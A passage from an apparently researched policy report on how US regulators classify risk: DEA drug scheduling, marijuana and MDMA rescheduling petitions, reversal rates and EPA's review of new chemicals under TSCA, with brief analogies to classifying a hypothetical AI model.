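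Thirty is about 0.6% of the estimated 4,800 members of the class, but it is most of those that have turned up in practice, since DEA knew of only 38 in November 2024. All 30 stayed in Schedule I, but this is weak evidence that the presumption produces no false alarms, because the 30 are far from a random sample. They came to DEA's attention because people were selling them, and sellers choose molecules they expect to act like fentanyl, while drug companies choose differently. GAO counted 31 fentanyl relatives that DEA had scheduled by name and that would otherwise have fit the class definition. Five of them, or 16%, were in Schedule II because they had medical uses, among them remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery. Nobody knows what share of the thousands of untested members would be useful or harmless.

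The evidence that the class order reduced trafficking is also weaker than it looks. Law enforcement reports of fentanyl-related substances that were not individually scheduled fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. But GAO's later figure excludes 5,065 reports of 11 substances that DEA had individually scheduled shortly before the class order. Including them gives 5,852, a fall of about 17%. China also imposed class-wide controls in May 2019, and GAO did not try to determine what caused the decline.

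Prosecutors gained more clearly, because they no longer had to persuade each jury that a chemical acts like fentanyl. Civil rights groups objected that, without that requirement, a defendant could go to prison over a substance that has no effect. By December 2020, federal prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the class order, so neither the benefit nor the harm had shown up on a large scale.

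The agencies that wanted the presumption also wanted a fast procedure for removing or rescheduling individual substances. In the version that Throckmorton described, the health department would look mainly at a substance's opioid activity, adding three other factors where evidence existed. If it found less potential for abuse than in Schedule V, the least restrictive class, the Justice Department would have 90 days to remove the substance from control. If it found some potential for abuse but less than in Schedules I and II, the Justice Department would have the same 90 days to move the substance to Schedule III. The HALT Fentanyl Act contains no such procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Removing a harmless substance therefore requires either an act of Congress or the full eight-factor evaluation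 and rulemaking, and that evaluation may well be the substance's first.

### Why medical use decides the class

The statute requires an accepted medical use for Schedules II to V. DEA has concluded that a drug of abuse without one can go only in Schedule I, even if it is much less dangerous than heroin. One objection to this reading is that Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse, so a mildly risky drug with no medical use fits none of the five schedules. A federal appeals court wrote in 1977, in a case brought by the marijuana reform group NORML, that a lack of accepted medical use did not inevitably put a drug in Schedule I, but DEA kept its reading.

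On that reading, evidence that a drug is fairly safe will not move it to a less restrictive schedule. The applicant has to show either that the drug is useful or that its potential for abuse is too low for any schedule. The second route has mostly worked for drugs scheduled on an emergency basis. For example, DEA temporarily scheduled the stimulant TFMPP in September 2002 and released it in March 2004, after the health department declined to recommend control. According to GAO, as of 2021 DEA had never removed a drug from Schedule I for low abuse potential after placing it there through ordinary rulemaking.

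The decision rule from the previous section gives some support to counting usefulness. Society loses little by keeping a useless drug under strict control, so *K* is small and even a modest risk justifies the strict class. But DEA's reading treats an unproven use as no use at all. If an AI law worked this way, M's maker could show that M was no more dangerous than its rival and still fail to get its classification lowered, because it lacked evidence that M did enough good.

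### Two tests of accepted medical use

FDA approval is the simplest way to establish medical use. For drugs without it, DEA adopted a test in 1992 with five parts, all of which a drug must pass. A federal appeals court upheld DEA's decision in 1994. In August 2023 the health department applied a looser, two-part test when it recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III. The table shows how the marijuana plant, not any purified compound from it, did on each test.

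| Test | Requirement | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| DEA, 1992 | Known and reproducible chemistry | Fails, because the plant's mix of compounds varies |
| | Adequate safety studies | Fails |
| | Adequate, well-controlled studies proving that it works | Fails |
| | Acceptance by qualified experts | Fails, because experts disagree |
| | Widely available scientific evidence | Fails |
| Health department, 2023 | Widespread current medical use by licensed providers, under programs that state or other authorities permit | Passes: more than 30,000 providers could recommend it to over 6 million registered patients |
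| | Some credible scientific support for treating at least one condition | Passes for pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness |

The failures are DEA's findings from 2016, when it rejected a petition, and the passes are the health department's from 2023. Marijuana didn't change much in those seven years, though more states had legalized its medical use. The results differ mostly because the two agencies used different tests. DEA's test requires roughly the kind of proof that FDA requires for a new medicine, which is hard to supply for a plant that many people grow in many varieties. The health department's test requires that doctors already use the drug under some official program and that credible evidence supports that use.

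The attorney general asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, to settle the matter. On April 11, 2024, the office concluded that DEA's approach was too narrow, mainly because it disregarded widespread clinical experience that state medical regulators had authorized. The office found that a drug that passes the two-part test has an accepted medical use, even if it lacks FDA approval and fails the five-part test. It also advised that placing marijuana in Schedule III would satisfy US treaty obligations if DEA added a few controls, such as import and export permits. Finally, it said that DEA must accept the health department's scientific and medical findings until formal rulemaking begins, and give them significant weight after that.

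The strongest argument against the looser test is that widespread use doesn't show a treatment works. Doctors have prescribed many remedies that later failed in trials, and "some credible scientific support" is much weaker than proof. But the stricter test requires studies that Schedule I makes harder to run, and companies have little reason to pay for trials of a plant they cannot patent.

The two-part test is still not easy to pass. The health department applied it to the seven fentanyl relatives in the September 2025 rule, and all seven failed both parts, according to the Federal Register. The test also doesn't help new drugs. Marijuana could show widespread medical use only because states had permitted that use for decades despite the federal prohibition. A new molecule in the fentanyl class has no such history and could not lawfully acquire one, since doctors may not prescribe it.

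In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III through ordinary rulemaking. That proposal was still pending on April 23, 2026, when the department issued an order under its treaty power instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the order moved marijuana in FDA-approved medicines and marijuana covered by a state medical license to Schedule III. The acting attorney general did not have to make the usual findings, but chose the schedule that best matched the health department's. Other marijuana stayed in Schedule I pending a hearing on the wider proposal, so marijuana's schedule now depends partly on the license of the business that handles it.

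### How Epidiolex got out

Epidiolex left Schedule I by the conventional route, in which a company proves that a specific medicine works. It is an oral solution of purified cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis that doesn't make people high and that was then in Schedule I as a derivative of marijuana. GW Pharmaceuticals, a British company, developed Epidiolex for two rare and severe forms of childhood epilepsy, Dravet syndrome and Lennox-Gastaut syndrome.

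GW first needed a consistent product. It extracted and purified cannabidiol from plants it grew for the purpose, so every bottle held a known dose with almost no THC, the compound that makes people high. This solved the chemistry problem that had counted against the whole plant.

The company then had to show that the medicine worked, so it ran three randomized, placebo-controlled trials with 516 patients in total. In the Dravet trial, which Devinsky and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017, 120 children and young adults took either cannabidiol or a placebo on top of their usual drugs. The median number of convulsive seizures fell from 12.4 to 5.9 a month with cannabidiol, and from 14.9 to 14.1 with the placebo. The trials also found side effects, including sleepiness and signs of liver injury. FDA required the benefits to outweigh the risks, and it put a liver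 warning on the label.

GW also had to produce evidence on abuse, which isn't required for most medicines. In one study, recreational drug users took single doses of up to 4,500 mg, several times a normal dose. They reported liking the drug about as much as a placebo, and much less than the sedative alprazolam or synthetic THC. In another study, adults took cannabidiol daily for four weeks and showed no withdrawal symptoms when they stopped. Because either study could have revealed a problem, the results were more persuasive than an absence of abuse reports would have been.

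FDA approved Epidiolex, a cannabidiol drug, on June 25, 2018, which settled the question of medical use. The health department thought the abuse evidence allowed cannabidiol to come out of the schedules completely, but it recommended Schedule V because DEA's position was that the 1961 drug treaty required some control. DEA issued the order on September 28 under its treaty power, so it did not have to take public comments or hold a hearing. DEA officials later told GAO that moves out of Schedule I generally start with FDA approval.

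DEA's order downgraded only FDA-approved cannabidiol medicines with no more than 0.1% THC, so a shop selling cannabidiol oil gained nothing from GW's trials. That December Congress removed hemp, meaning cannabis with no more than 0.3% THC, from the legal definition of marijuana. This removed hemp-derived cannabidiol from the schedules without requiring sellers to show that it was safe or effective. Epidiolex also benefited, and in April 2020 GW announced that the medicine was no longer a controlled substance.

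## Drug scheduling: petitions, delays and reversal rates

GW Pharmaceuticals could pay for three clinical trials because it had a medicine to sell. Patients, doctors and advocacy groups who think a drug is in the wrong schedule rarely have a product of their own, so they petition DEA instead. Between 1972 and 2011, petitioners made five serious attempts to get marijuana out of Schedule I, and DEA refused all five after a median wait of six years and eight months.

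### From petition to court

Any interested party can file a petition, which must state the requested change and the grounds for it. DEA can return petitions it finds incomplete. Once DEA accepts a petition, it collects data and asks the health department for the eight-factor evaluation. The statute gives the department "a reasonable time" to respond and sets no deadline for DEA. Congress meant the department to decide the scientific questions and DEA to decide the law-enforcement ones. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Marks (2025) argues that this division has collapsed and that law enforcement officials have taken over powers reserved for health experts.

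If the evaluation doesn't persuade DEA, the agency denies the petition by letter, without a hearing. Otherwise DEA publishes a proposed rule and takes comments. The 2024 marijuana proposal drew about 43,000. People with a stake in the outcome can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works inside the agency. Witnesses testify and face cross-examination, and whoever wants the new rule bears the burden of proof. The judge can only recommend a result. The DEA administrator can reject the recommendation, and the attorney general, who delegated the power to DEA, can make the decision instead.

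A party that loses a DEA scheduling decision has 30 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court must accept DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. When it finds a decision badly reasoned, it normally returns the case to DEA rather than choosing a schedule itself. Fewer people can sue than can petition, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury.

DEA sometimes decides a petition without consulting the health department. In February 2022 Sunil Aggarwal, a palliative care doctor in Seattle, asked the agency to move psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms, to Schedule II. DEA refused in under eight months without asking for an evaluation. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that DEA had not adequately explained its refusal and sent the case back to the agency. DEA sent the petition to the health department in August 2025, three and a half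 years after Aggarwal filed it.

### The marijuana petitions

| Petitioner | Filed | DEA's final decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORML and others | May 1972 | March 1992 | 19 years 10 months | Denied; court upheld the denial in February 1994 |
| Jon Gettman, a researcher, and *High Times* magazine | July 1995 | March 2001 | 5 years 8 months | Denied; court dismissed the appeal in 2002 |
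| Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | October 2002 | June 2011 | 8 years 8 months | Denied; court upheld the denial in 2013 |
| Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | December 2009 | August 2016 | 6 years 8 months | Denied |
| The governors of Rhode Island and Washington | November 2011 | August 2016 | 4 years 8 months | Denied |

A California prisoner, Stephen Zyszkiewicz, tried again in January 2020 with a single handwritten page. DEA turned it down within four months.

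The health department's scientific work explains only part of the delay. DEA kept Gettman's petition for more than two years before sending it to the department, which took another three. The department finished evaluating the 2002 petition in December 2006, but DEA took another four and a half years to answer it, doing so a month after the petitioners asked a court to order a decision.

Gettman argued that marijuana's potential for abuse was too low for Schedule I or II. He lost because DEA puts any drug of abuse without an accepted medical use in Schedule I, whatever its risks. His appeal failed because neither he nor the magazine could show that the denial had injured them. The governors argued that marijuana did have a medical use, pointing to state programs, and lost because marijuana failed DEA's five-part test for accepted medical use.

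NORML's 1972 petition took so long partly because DEA kept losing in court. DEA's predecessor refused to accept the filing, arguing that the drug treaty left it no choice. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back in 1974, 1977 and 1980, and a judge held a full hearing on medical use only after that.

### The judge DEA overruled

The judge, Francis Young, recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II in September 1988. He found that a significant minority of doctors accepted it as a treatment for chemotherapy nausea and muscle spasticity, and thought that was enough for the medical use to count as accepted. The DEA's administrator, John Lawn, rejected the recommendation in December 1989, dismissing much of the evidence as anecdote.

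In 1991 the appeals court sent the case back again. It doubted that any illegal drug could meet some of Lawn's criteria, since a Schedule I drug could hardly be in general use or widely available. Lawn's successor dropped those criteria in 1992, adopted the five-part test and denied the petition again. The court upheld that decision in 1994.

Young had already heard a similar case on MDMA, also known as ecstasy. In 1984 DEA proposed putting MDMA in Schedule I, and a group of psychiatrists and researchers who thought it might help in therapy asked for a hearing. DEA placed the drug in Schedule I by emergency order in 1985 while the hearing went on. In May 1986 Young found that MDMA met none of the three requirements for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III, but Lawn put it in Schedule I.

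A federal appeals court in Boston threw out Lawn's order in September 1987 because he had treated the lack of FDA approval as proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use. MDMA left Schedule I that December. DEA then wrote a new justification that did not depend on FDA approval, and the drug returned to Schedule I in March 1988. The psychiatrists had won before both the judge and the appeals court, but MDMA was out of Schedule I for only three months.

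These cases show that a favorable ruling has little effect when the losing agency makes the final decision. They don't show that DEA's judges generally favor lower schedules, because Young wrote both recommendations.

### Marijuana since 2022

The latest attempt began on October 6, 2022, with a request from President Biden rather than a petition. The health department recommended Schedule III on August 29, 2023, less than 11 months later. The legal steps have taken far longer. The attorney general proposed the move in May 2024, after the Office of Legal Counsel had rejected DEA's approach to medical use. DEA then scheduled a hearing, but in January 2025 the judge stayed it so that participants who favored the move could appeal to the DEA administrator. They complained that DEA officials were working against the proposal they were supposed to defend. The case then stalled for nearly a year,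 according to *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that follows GAO's chronology.

In an executive order signed on December 18, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to finish moving marijuana to Schedule III. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a partial move under its treaty power. Five days later, it withdrew the 2024 hearing notice and scheduled a new hearing on all marijuana.

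At that hearing, which ran from June 29 to July 15, DEA argued for the kind of change it had refused for half a century. Opponents of the change included Smart Approaches to Marijuana, three states and a drug-testing association. NORML and other groups that wanted marijuana out of Schedule I could not take part, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026).

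Each side got useful admissions from the other's witnesses. Kenneth Finn, a pain doctor who opposed rescheduling marijuana, had recommended it to pain patients. Bertha Madras, another opposition witness, accepted that some studies showed benefits but said they were too weak to win FDA approval. On the other side, an FDA official acknowledged that the agency had set the five-part test aside for marijuana, and a DEA pharmacologist testified that marijuana failed it. The last two accounts come from *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) in The Drug Report, an outlet that opposes rescheduling, but neither is surprising given DEA's 2016 findings.

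The more consequential argument was about the burden of proof. *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (DEA, 2026) argues that the agency must give the health department's findings significant deference, may not assess the science afresh, and can overturn the findings only if opponents' evidence is strong enough to rebut them. The side that wants the new rule still formally bears the burden, but once it has the department's support, opponents have to do most of the proving. The same deference would have worked against petitioners in 2016, when the department recommended keeping marijuana in Schedule I.

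DEA also had to show that marijuana has less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II. The health department compared emergency visits, overdose deaths and addiction for marijuana with those for drugs such as heroin, cocaine, oxycodone and alcohol, much as Model M's maker would compare M with its rival. It found that marijuana rarely had the worst outcomes. In one survey it used, 9% of people who had ever used marijuana had become dependent, compared with 15% for alcohol, 23% for opiates and 32% for tobacco.

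That comparison has two weaknesses. The survey dates from the early 1990s, and the brief itself acknowledges that marijuana has become much more potent over the past 30 years. Alcohol and tobacco are also poor guides to the right schedule, because Congress exempted both from the act. The comparison with heroin and oxycodone is more useful, because marijuana has to be safer than the drugs in their two schedules.

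### The GAO study

On September 23, 2026, GAO published a study of how DEA and FDA schedule drugs (GAO-26-108623). It covered 208 substances that DEA acted on between 2020 and 2025. For 95 of them, the law required DEA to request and consider an evaluation from the health department, and DEA did so every time. DEA handled the other 113 through procedures that don't require one, such as emergency orders. DEA had published final decisions on 84 of the 95, and all 84 matched the health department's recommendation.

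That record is less impressive because the law leaves DEA little room to disagree. As far as public records show, most of the 84 decisions added new illicit drugs to the schedules, probably including the 30 or so fentanyl relatives that DEA listed individually between 2021 and 2025. The two agencies' agreement that a street opioid belongs in Schedule I is little evidence of how they would handle a request to move a drug out.

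GAO was more worried about how the agencies reach their decisions. DEA has no written policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances, and FDA has none for conducting evaluations or developing recommendations. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) reports that DEA officials told GAO the statute was clear enough and their scientists well qualified. FDA officials said each evaluation was too individual for a written policy, so FDA staff learn the method from one another. FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse about how to consult on scheduling is more than 40 years old and refers to offices that no longer exist.

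FDA has also never defined "potential for abuse", although every scheduling decision depends on it. Officials told GAO that they use "professional judgment". That isn't the same as having no criteria. DEA's brief lists four signs of abuse taken from the act's legislative history:

- people take the drug in amounts that endanger themselves or others
- significant quantities leak out of legitimate supply
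- people take it on their own initiative and not on medical advice
- it is closely related to a drug already known to have a potential for abuse

But these signs show only whether a drug has some potential for abuse. They don't show how much potential counts as "high", which separates Schedules I and II from the rest. FDA officials said this gap causes difficulty when a substance doesn't closely resemble one already on the schedules. Their example was xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. FDA took three years to send DEA a recommendation on it, and DEA had not finished its review by spring 2026. Xylazine stays outside the federal schedules until DEA acts, so the delay risks leaving a danger unaddressed.

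GAO warned that the lack of written procedures could make future decisions inconsistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. The bigger problem for a company seeking a downgrade under a similar system would be predicting the outcome, because it could read past decisions but could not look up what level of risk was low enough.

The study then delayed the marijuana case. Three opponents asked the judge, Derek Julius, to consider it, and on September 29 he paused the proceeding for two weeks. Hasse points out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026) that GAO made no finding about cannabis. In October the judge declined to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The opponents argued that the procedural gaps had fatally damaged the proposal,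 and DEA disagreed.

The judge had still not issued the recommendation on November 6, when *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on the last briefs. That was exactly 49 months after Biden's request, of which the health department's evaluation took fewer than 11. A final decision and probably a lawsuit will follow the recommendation.

### What has left Schedule I

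The main departures since 1970 are below. Several apply only to a particular product, and the rest of the substance stayed where it was.

| Substance | Year | Route | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etorphine hydrochloride, a sedative for large animals | 1970s | Approved veterinary product | Schedule II |
| Dextrorphan, a cough-suppressant relative | 1976 | DEA rule | Out |
| Difenoxin with atropine, for diarrhea | 1978 | Approved medicine | Schedules IV and V, by dose |
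| Sufentanil, a surgical painkiller | 1984 | Approved medicine | Schedule II |
| Dronabinol (synthetic THC) capsules | 1986 | Approved medicine | Schedule II, then III in 1999 |
| Benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl | 1986 | Emergency order ended | Out |
| Alfentanil, a surgical painkiller | 1987 | Approved medicine | Schedule II |
| MDMA | 1987 | Court order | Out for three months, then back |
| LAAM, for opioid addiction | 1993 | Approved medicine | Schedule II |
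| GHB in approved products, for narcolepsy | 2002 | Approved medicine, under a rule Congress wrote in 2000 | Schedule III |
| TFMPP | 2004 | Emergency order ended | Out |
| Dronabinol oral solution | 2017 | Approved medicine | Schedule II |
| Cannabidiol in approved medicines | 2018 | Approved medicine, by treaty order | Schedule V, then out in 2020 |
| Hemp | 2018 | Act of Congress | Out |
| Marijuana in approved medicines or under a state medical license | 2026 | Treaty order | Schedule III |

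Nine of the 15 entries in the table depended on the approval of a specific product. Dextrorphan is the only drug that DEA removed by an ordinary rule because it didn't belong on the schedules. Congress had put it there in 1970, so this is consistent with GAO's finding that DEA had never removed a drug for low abuse potential after adding it by ordinary rulemaking. None of the five marijuana petitions appears in the table.

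A legislature can settle a downgrade in advance, as Congress did with GHB. It ordered GHB into Schedule I because criminals were using it to drug victims, but the same law placed any FDA-approved GHB product in Schedule III. When the FDA approved one in 2002, there was no need to debate its schedule.

### Reversal rates

A reversal rate is the share of decided requests for a lower classification that are granted. The rate for Schedule I drugs is close to either 0% or 100%, depending on what one counts.

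| What is counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major outside petitions to lower marijuana's schedule, decided by 2016 | 0 of 5 succeeded | 0% |
| Judge's recommendations of a lower schedule than DEA wanted (MDMA and marijuana) | DEA adopted 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Products in the table above that had FDA approval | 9 of 9 moved down | 100% |
| Final decisions from 2020 to 2025 that needed a health department evaluation | 84 of 84 matched the recommendation | 100% |
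| Court rulings on the marijuana petitions, MDMA and psilocybin | 6 of 10 went against DEA | 60% |
| The same 10 rulings, counting only those that got a drug out of Schedule I | 1 of 10, for three months | 10% |

The 100% figure measures how often the two agencies agreed, not how often classifications were reversed. It is consistent with the 0% success rate for petitions because the health department recommended Schedule I for marijuana in its evaluations of all five petitions, so DEA's refusals would have counted as agreement. When the department changed its recommendation in 2023, DEA's proposal changed with it. An outside petitioner mostly needs to persuade the health department, which no marijuana petitioner did for 50 years.

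FDA approval reliably leads to rescheduling because it settles the question of medical use, which rules out Schedule I. Since 2015, Congress has also required DEA to schedule a newly approved drug within 90 days of receiving both the approval and the health department's recommendation. DEA still has no such deadline for outside petitions. However, the 100% rate covers only products that FDA approved. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and FDA turned down MDMA-assisted therapy in 2024. A company starting trials on a Schedule I drug should therefore estimate its odds of rescheduling at roughly one in ten, not nine out of nine.

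The kind of request matters as well as the applicant. Companies asked for a lower class for one standardized product, while marijuana petitioners asked for it for a whole plant, in every strength and from every grower. Companies have also won the removal of drugs from Schedule II, which covers drugs derived from opium, including some that cannot produce a high. AstraZeneca petitioned in 2012 to remove naloxegol, a constipation drug that blocks opioid receptors in the gut, and DEA did so in 2015. Alkermes petitioned in 2014 to remove samidorphan, another opioid blocker, and DEA did so in 2021. These cases don't give a success rate without a count of refusals, but they show that outsiders can win with laboratory and clinical evidence about one molecule.

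Courts ruled against DEA more often than not, but almost always because of its reasoning or procedure. The agency could fix either and reach the same result, as it did with MDMA and with NORML's petition. Of the other four rulings, two upheld DEA's decisions and two dismissed the challenges. Gettman brought one of the dismissed challenges. Researchers brought the other over Zyszkiewicz's handwritten petition, and they lost in 2021 because they had never filed a petition of their own.

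All these rates also leave out undecided requests. A count made in 1990 would have missed NORML's petition, then 18 years old, and a count made today misses Aggarwal's. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) shows how much this omission can matter in a related process, in which religious groups ask DEA for permission to use a controlled drug without changing its schedule. DEA received 24 such requests between fiscal year 2016 and January 2024 and granted none, but some petitioners had withdrawn and others were still waiting, one for almost eight years. An average of decision times would also leave that petitioner out.

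## New chemicals in the United States and Europe

DEA has no deadline for answering a petition to reschedule a drug, but since 1976 the law has given the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review each new industrial chemical. Until 2016, a company could start production if those 90 days passed without an objection. Now it has to wait for EPA's decision, and most reviews run far past the deadline.

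### The 1976 law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals such as solvents, plastics and detergent ingredients, and leaves drugs, food and pesticides to other laws. EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, and companies could keep making them without a safety review. Over the next 40 years the agency limited or banned only five existing chemicals, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA’s Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act Deadlines* (2020).

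The maker of a new chemical, one that isn't on the inventory, must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before starting production. The notice describes the chemical's structure, the planned uses and volume, the workers who will handle it and how the company will dispose of the waste. The maker must submit any test results it has, but the law doesn't require it to run tests first. In 2005 GAO reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data.

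Under the original law, EPA could restrict a new chemical that it thought might present an unreasonable risk, but it had to act before the review period ended. It could order tests only if it had some reason to suspect a risk, which it rarely had for an untested chemical. The agency made formal findings on about 20% of notices. It "dropped" the other 80% and let the chemicals go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

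Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (2026) that the 80% were a mixture. In some cases, staff had taken a quick look and felt confident that people could use the chemical safely. In others, the 90 days ran out before they knew enough to be sure. Freedhoff gives no figures for the split, so the number of missed dangers among the dropped notices is unknown.

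### The 2016 amendment

Congress amended the act in June 2016 with near-unanimous support. EPA must now make one of five findings on every notice, and the company may not start production until EPA has done so.

| EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start, sometimes with a rule limiting other uses |
| EPA has too little information to evaluate it | An order that restricts the chemical, or keeps it off the market until the company has tested it |
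| It may present an unreasonable risk | The same |
| The company will make a lot of it, and many people or much of the environment will be exposed | An order that restricts it |
| It presents an unreasonable risk | An order or rule that restricts or prohibits it |

Most restrictions take the form of a consent order, a legal agreement that EPA negotiates with the company. It might cap releases into rivers, require gloves and respirators, or limit how much the company can make before it completes a toxicity study. The order binds only the company that signed it, so EPA usually follows it with a significant new use rule, which requires anyone else to notify the agency before using the chemical outside the order's limits. The agency has 90 days after an order to start writing that rule or decide against one.

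This is the arrangement described earlier, in which the regulator must make a finding either way. In practice it works like a presumption of high risk, because a lack of information is itself a ground for restricting the chemical, so the company loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Congress seems not to have expected such a large change. EPA had advised that the new text would write its existing practice into law, which is also how Freedhoff, then a Senate aide, remembers it. Staff who reviewed new chemicals later told Freedhoff they were shocked when they read the final act. EPA estimated that the number of findings it had to make rose about fivefold.

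### One notice from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to make 100,000 kg a year of a new detergent ingredient. The numbers in this example are invented, but the order of events follows the 13 steps in GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025).

EPA staff first check that the notice is complete, which starts the 90-day review period. Chemists confirm that the ingredient isn't already on the inventory and estimate basic properties, such as how well it dissolves in water. Other specialists then assess, at the same time, how long it lasts in the environment and how toxic it is to wildlife and to people.

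The company has sent no fish studies, so the reviewers look for studies of detergents with a similar structure. Long-term tests on those detergents found harm to fish at 100 micrograms per liter. The reviewers divide this by 10 to allow for uncertainty, which gives a level of concern of 10 micrograms per liter.

After a meeting to share findings, engineers estimate how much of the ingredient will escape. The company's customer will use 400 kg on each of 250 working days and wash about 5%, or 20 kg a day, down the drain. A treatment plant removes 90% of that, so 2 kg a day reaches a river that carries 500 million liters a day. The concentration in the river is 4 micrograms per liter, well under the level of concern.

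The planned use therefore looks safe. But if EPA clears the ingredient without restriction and production begins, it goes on the inventory, and anyone may make it in any quantity and for any purpose. A second customer on a river a third as large would produce a concentration of 12 micrograms per liter. The case manager presents the options to EPA's managers, who conclude that the ingredient may present an unreasonable risk. The company signs an order that forbids releases above 10 micrograms per liter and requires it to keep records, and EPA proposes a rule that applies the same limit to everyone else.

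Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who now advises chemical companies, described a real case of this kind in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026). The product was a biodegradable laundry ingredient, and EPA's only concern was harm to aquatic life. EPA found no risk under its worst-case assumptions. Using the agency's own models, Engler's firm calculated that one plant would have to process seven times the ingredient's annual production to reach the level of concern. That amount was more than the whole US laundry detergent market. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway, because it could not be confident that nobody would ever exceed the limit.

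Engler argues that EPA now restricts any chemical with more than a low hazard, however much testing its maker has done, and that companies have stopped paying for tests because the results don't shorten the review or prevent the restriction. Engler speaks for an industry coalition, and EPA's statistics can't be used to check the claim because they don't separate well-tested chemicals from untested ones. If Engler is right, the rule discourages companies from producing the evidence it was meant to generate. M's maker would have the same reason to skip its tests if no result could change M's class.

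The best defense of EPA's approach is that a clearance applies to every future user, while the company's evidence covers only its own plans. Freedhoff makes a similar argument against a proposal that could require EPA to assume all companies will use effective controls because one does.

### Cleared, restricted and withdrawn

The figures for the earlier period come from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and the later ones come from EPA's current tables, which run through October 2025.

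| Outcome | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to October 2025 | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | about 87% | 34% | 66% | 18% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 8% | 45% | 20% | 68% |
| Not allowed, or not until tested | not listed separately | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 5% | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Number of notices | 40,151 | 2,357 | 402 | 148 |

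The 87% covers all notices except those that ended in a consent order, a significant new use rule or a withdrawal "in face of action", so it includes some that companies withdrew for other reasons. Still, restrictions were rare before 2016 and are now the most common outcome.

The law did not change between 2019 and 2025, but the share of notices cleared without restriction fell from 66% to 18%. Much of the drop came from a change in how EPA handled uses that the company had not planned. For a few years, the agency often covered those uses with a significant new use rule alone and cleared the notice itself. In March 2021 it announced that it would issue orders instead. Some chemicals in the 2019 "no restriction" row had limits on other uses, so the table exaggerates how lenient EPA was that year. The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA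 Mid-Year Update* (2026), EPA found only 13 new substances or uses unlikely to present an unreasonable risk and found that all the others it decided on might present one.

EPA has kept only 23 products off the market since 2016, either permanently or until the company tested them. Ten of those decisions came in fiscal year 2024, and nine involved Inhance Technologies, which treats plastic containers with fluorine in a process that creates toxic byproducts. A federal appeals court threw out all nine in March 2024 because the company had been using the process for decades, so EPA could not call it a new use.

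Some withdrawals would probably have been refusals, because a company that expects a bad finding can withdraw its notice first. Others may come from companies that lost their customers during a long review. EPA's tables don't give reasons for withdrawals after 2016, so they don't show how much of the 21% is due to each cause.

EPA's restrictions have also missed dangers. GenX, which DuPont developed to replace a more notorious chemical used in making Teflon, belongs to the PFAS family, whose members break down extremely slowly. In 2009 DuPont signed a consent order that required it to capture 99% of the GenX that its manufacturing would otherwise release. But the order didn't cover the GenX that another process at the same North Carolina plant was producing as a byproduct. In 2017 people living downstream learned that GenX was in their drinking water.

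In a more recent case, EPA issued orders that would have allowed new chemicals for fuel mixtures, although its own assessment found a very high cancer risk. The agency withdrew the orders after press reports and a lawsuit, which an article in the National Law Review calls a rare and perhaps unprecedented step. These cases don't show how often EPA misses dangers, but they do show that making a finding on every notice doesn't guarantee that each finding is correct.

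Some companies avoid the full process with a low-volume exemption, for chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kg a year. EPA has 30 days to review an application, and the exemption covers only the company that applied. This is the closest equivalent in US chemical law to a request for a lower classification, and EPA usually grants it. Between June 2016 and October 2025, EPA granted 2,113 applications for this and similar exemptions and denied 370, an approval rate of 85% among those it decided. The rate varied from 100% in fiscal year 2019 to 57% in 2022. In 2021 EPA said it would generally refuse low-volume exemptions for PFAS, which probably explains part of the drop.

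### Ninety days on paper

From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically met the 90-day limit in fewer than 10% of the full reviews it completed, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The law allows extensions to 180 days, but GAO found that between 53% and 90% of the 1,163 reviews took longer than that, as reported by Bergeson & Campbell, a chemicals law firm. The range presumably reflects differences between years.

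The backlog was no better in 2026. On May 28, 416 of the 453 chemicals under full review had passed the 90-day limit, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait because slow reviews stay in the backlog longer. But GAO counted completed reviews and found much the same problem.

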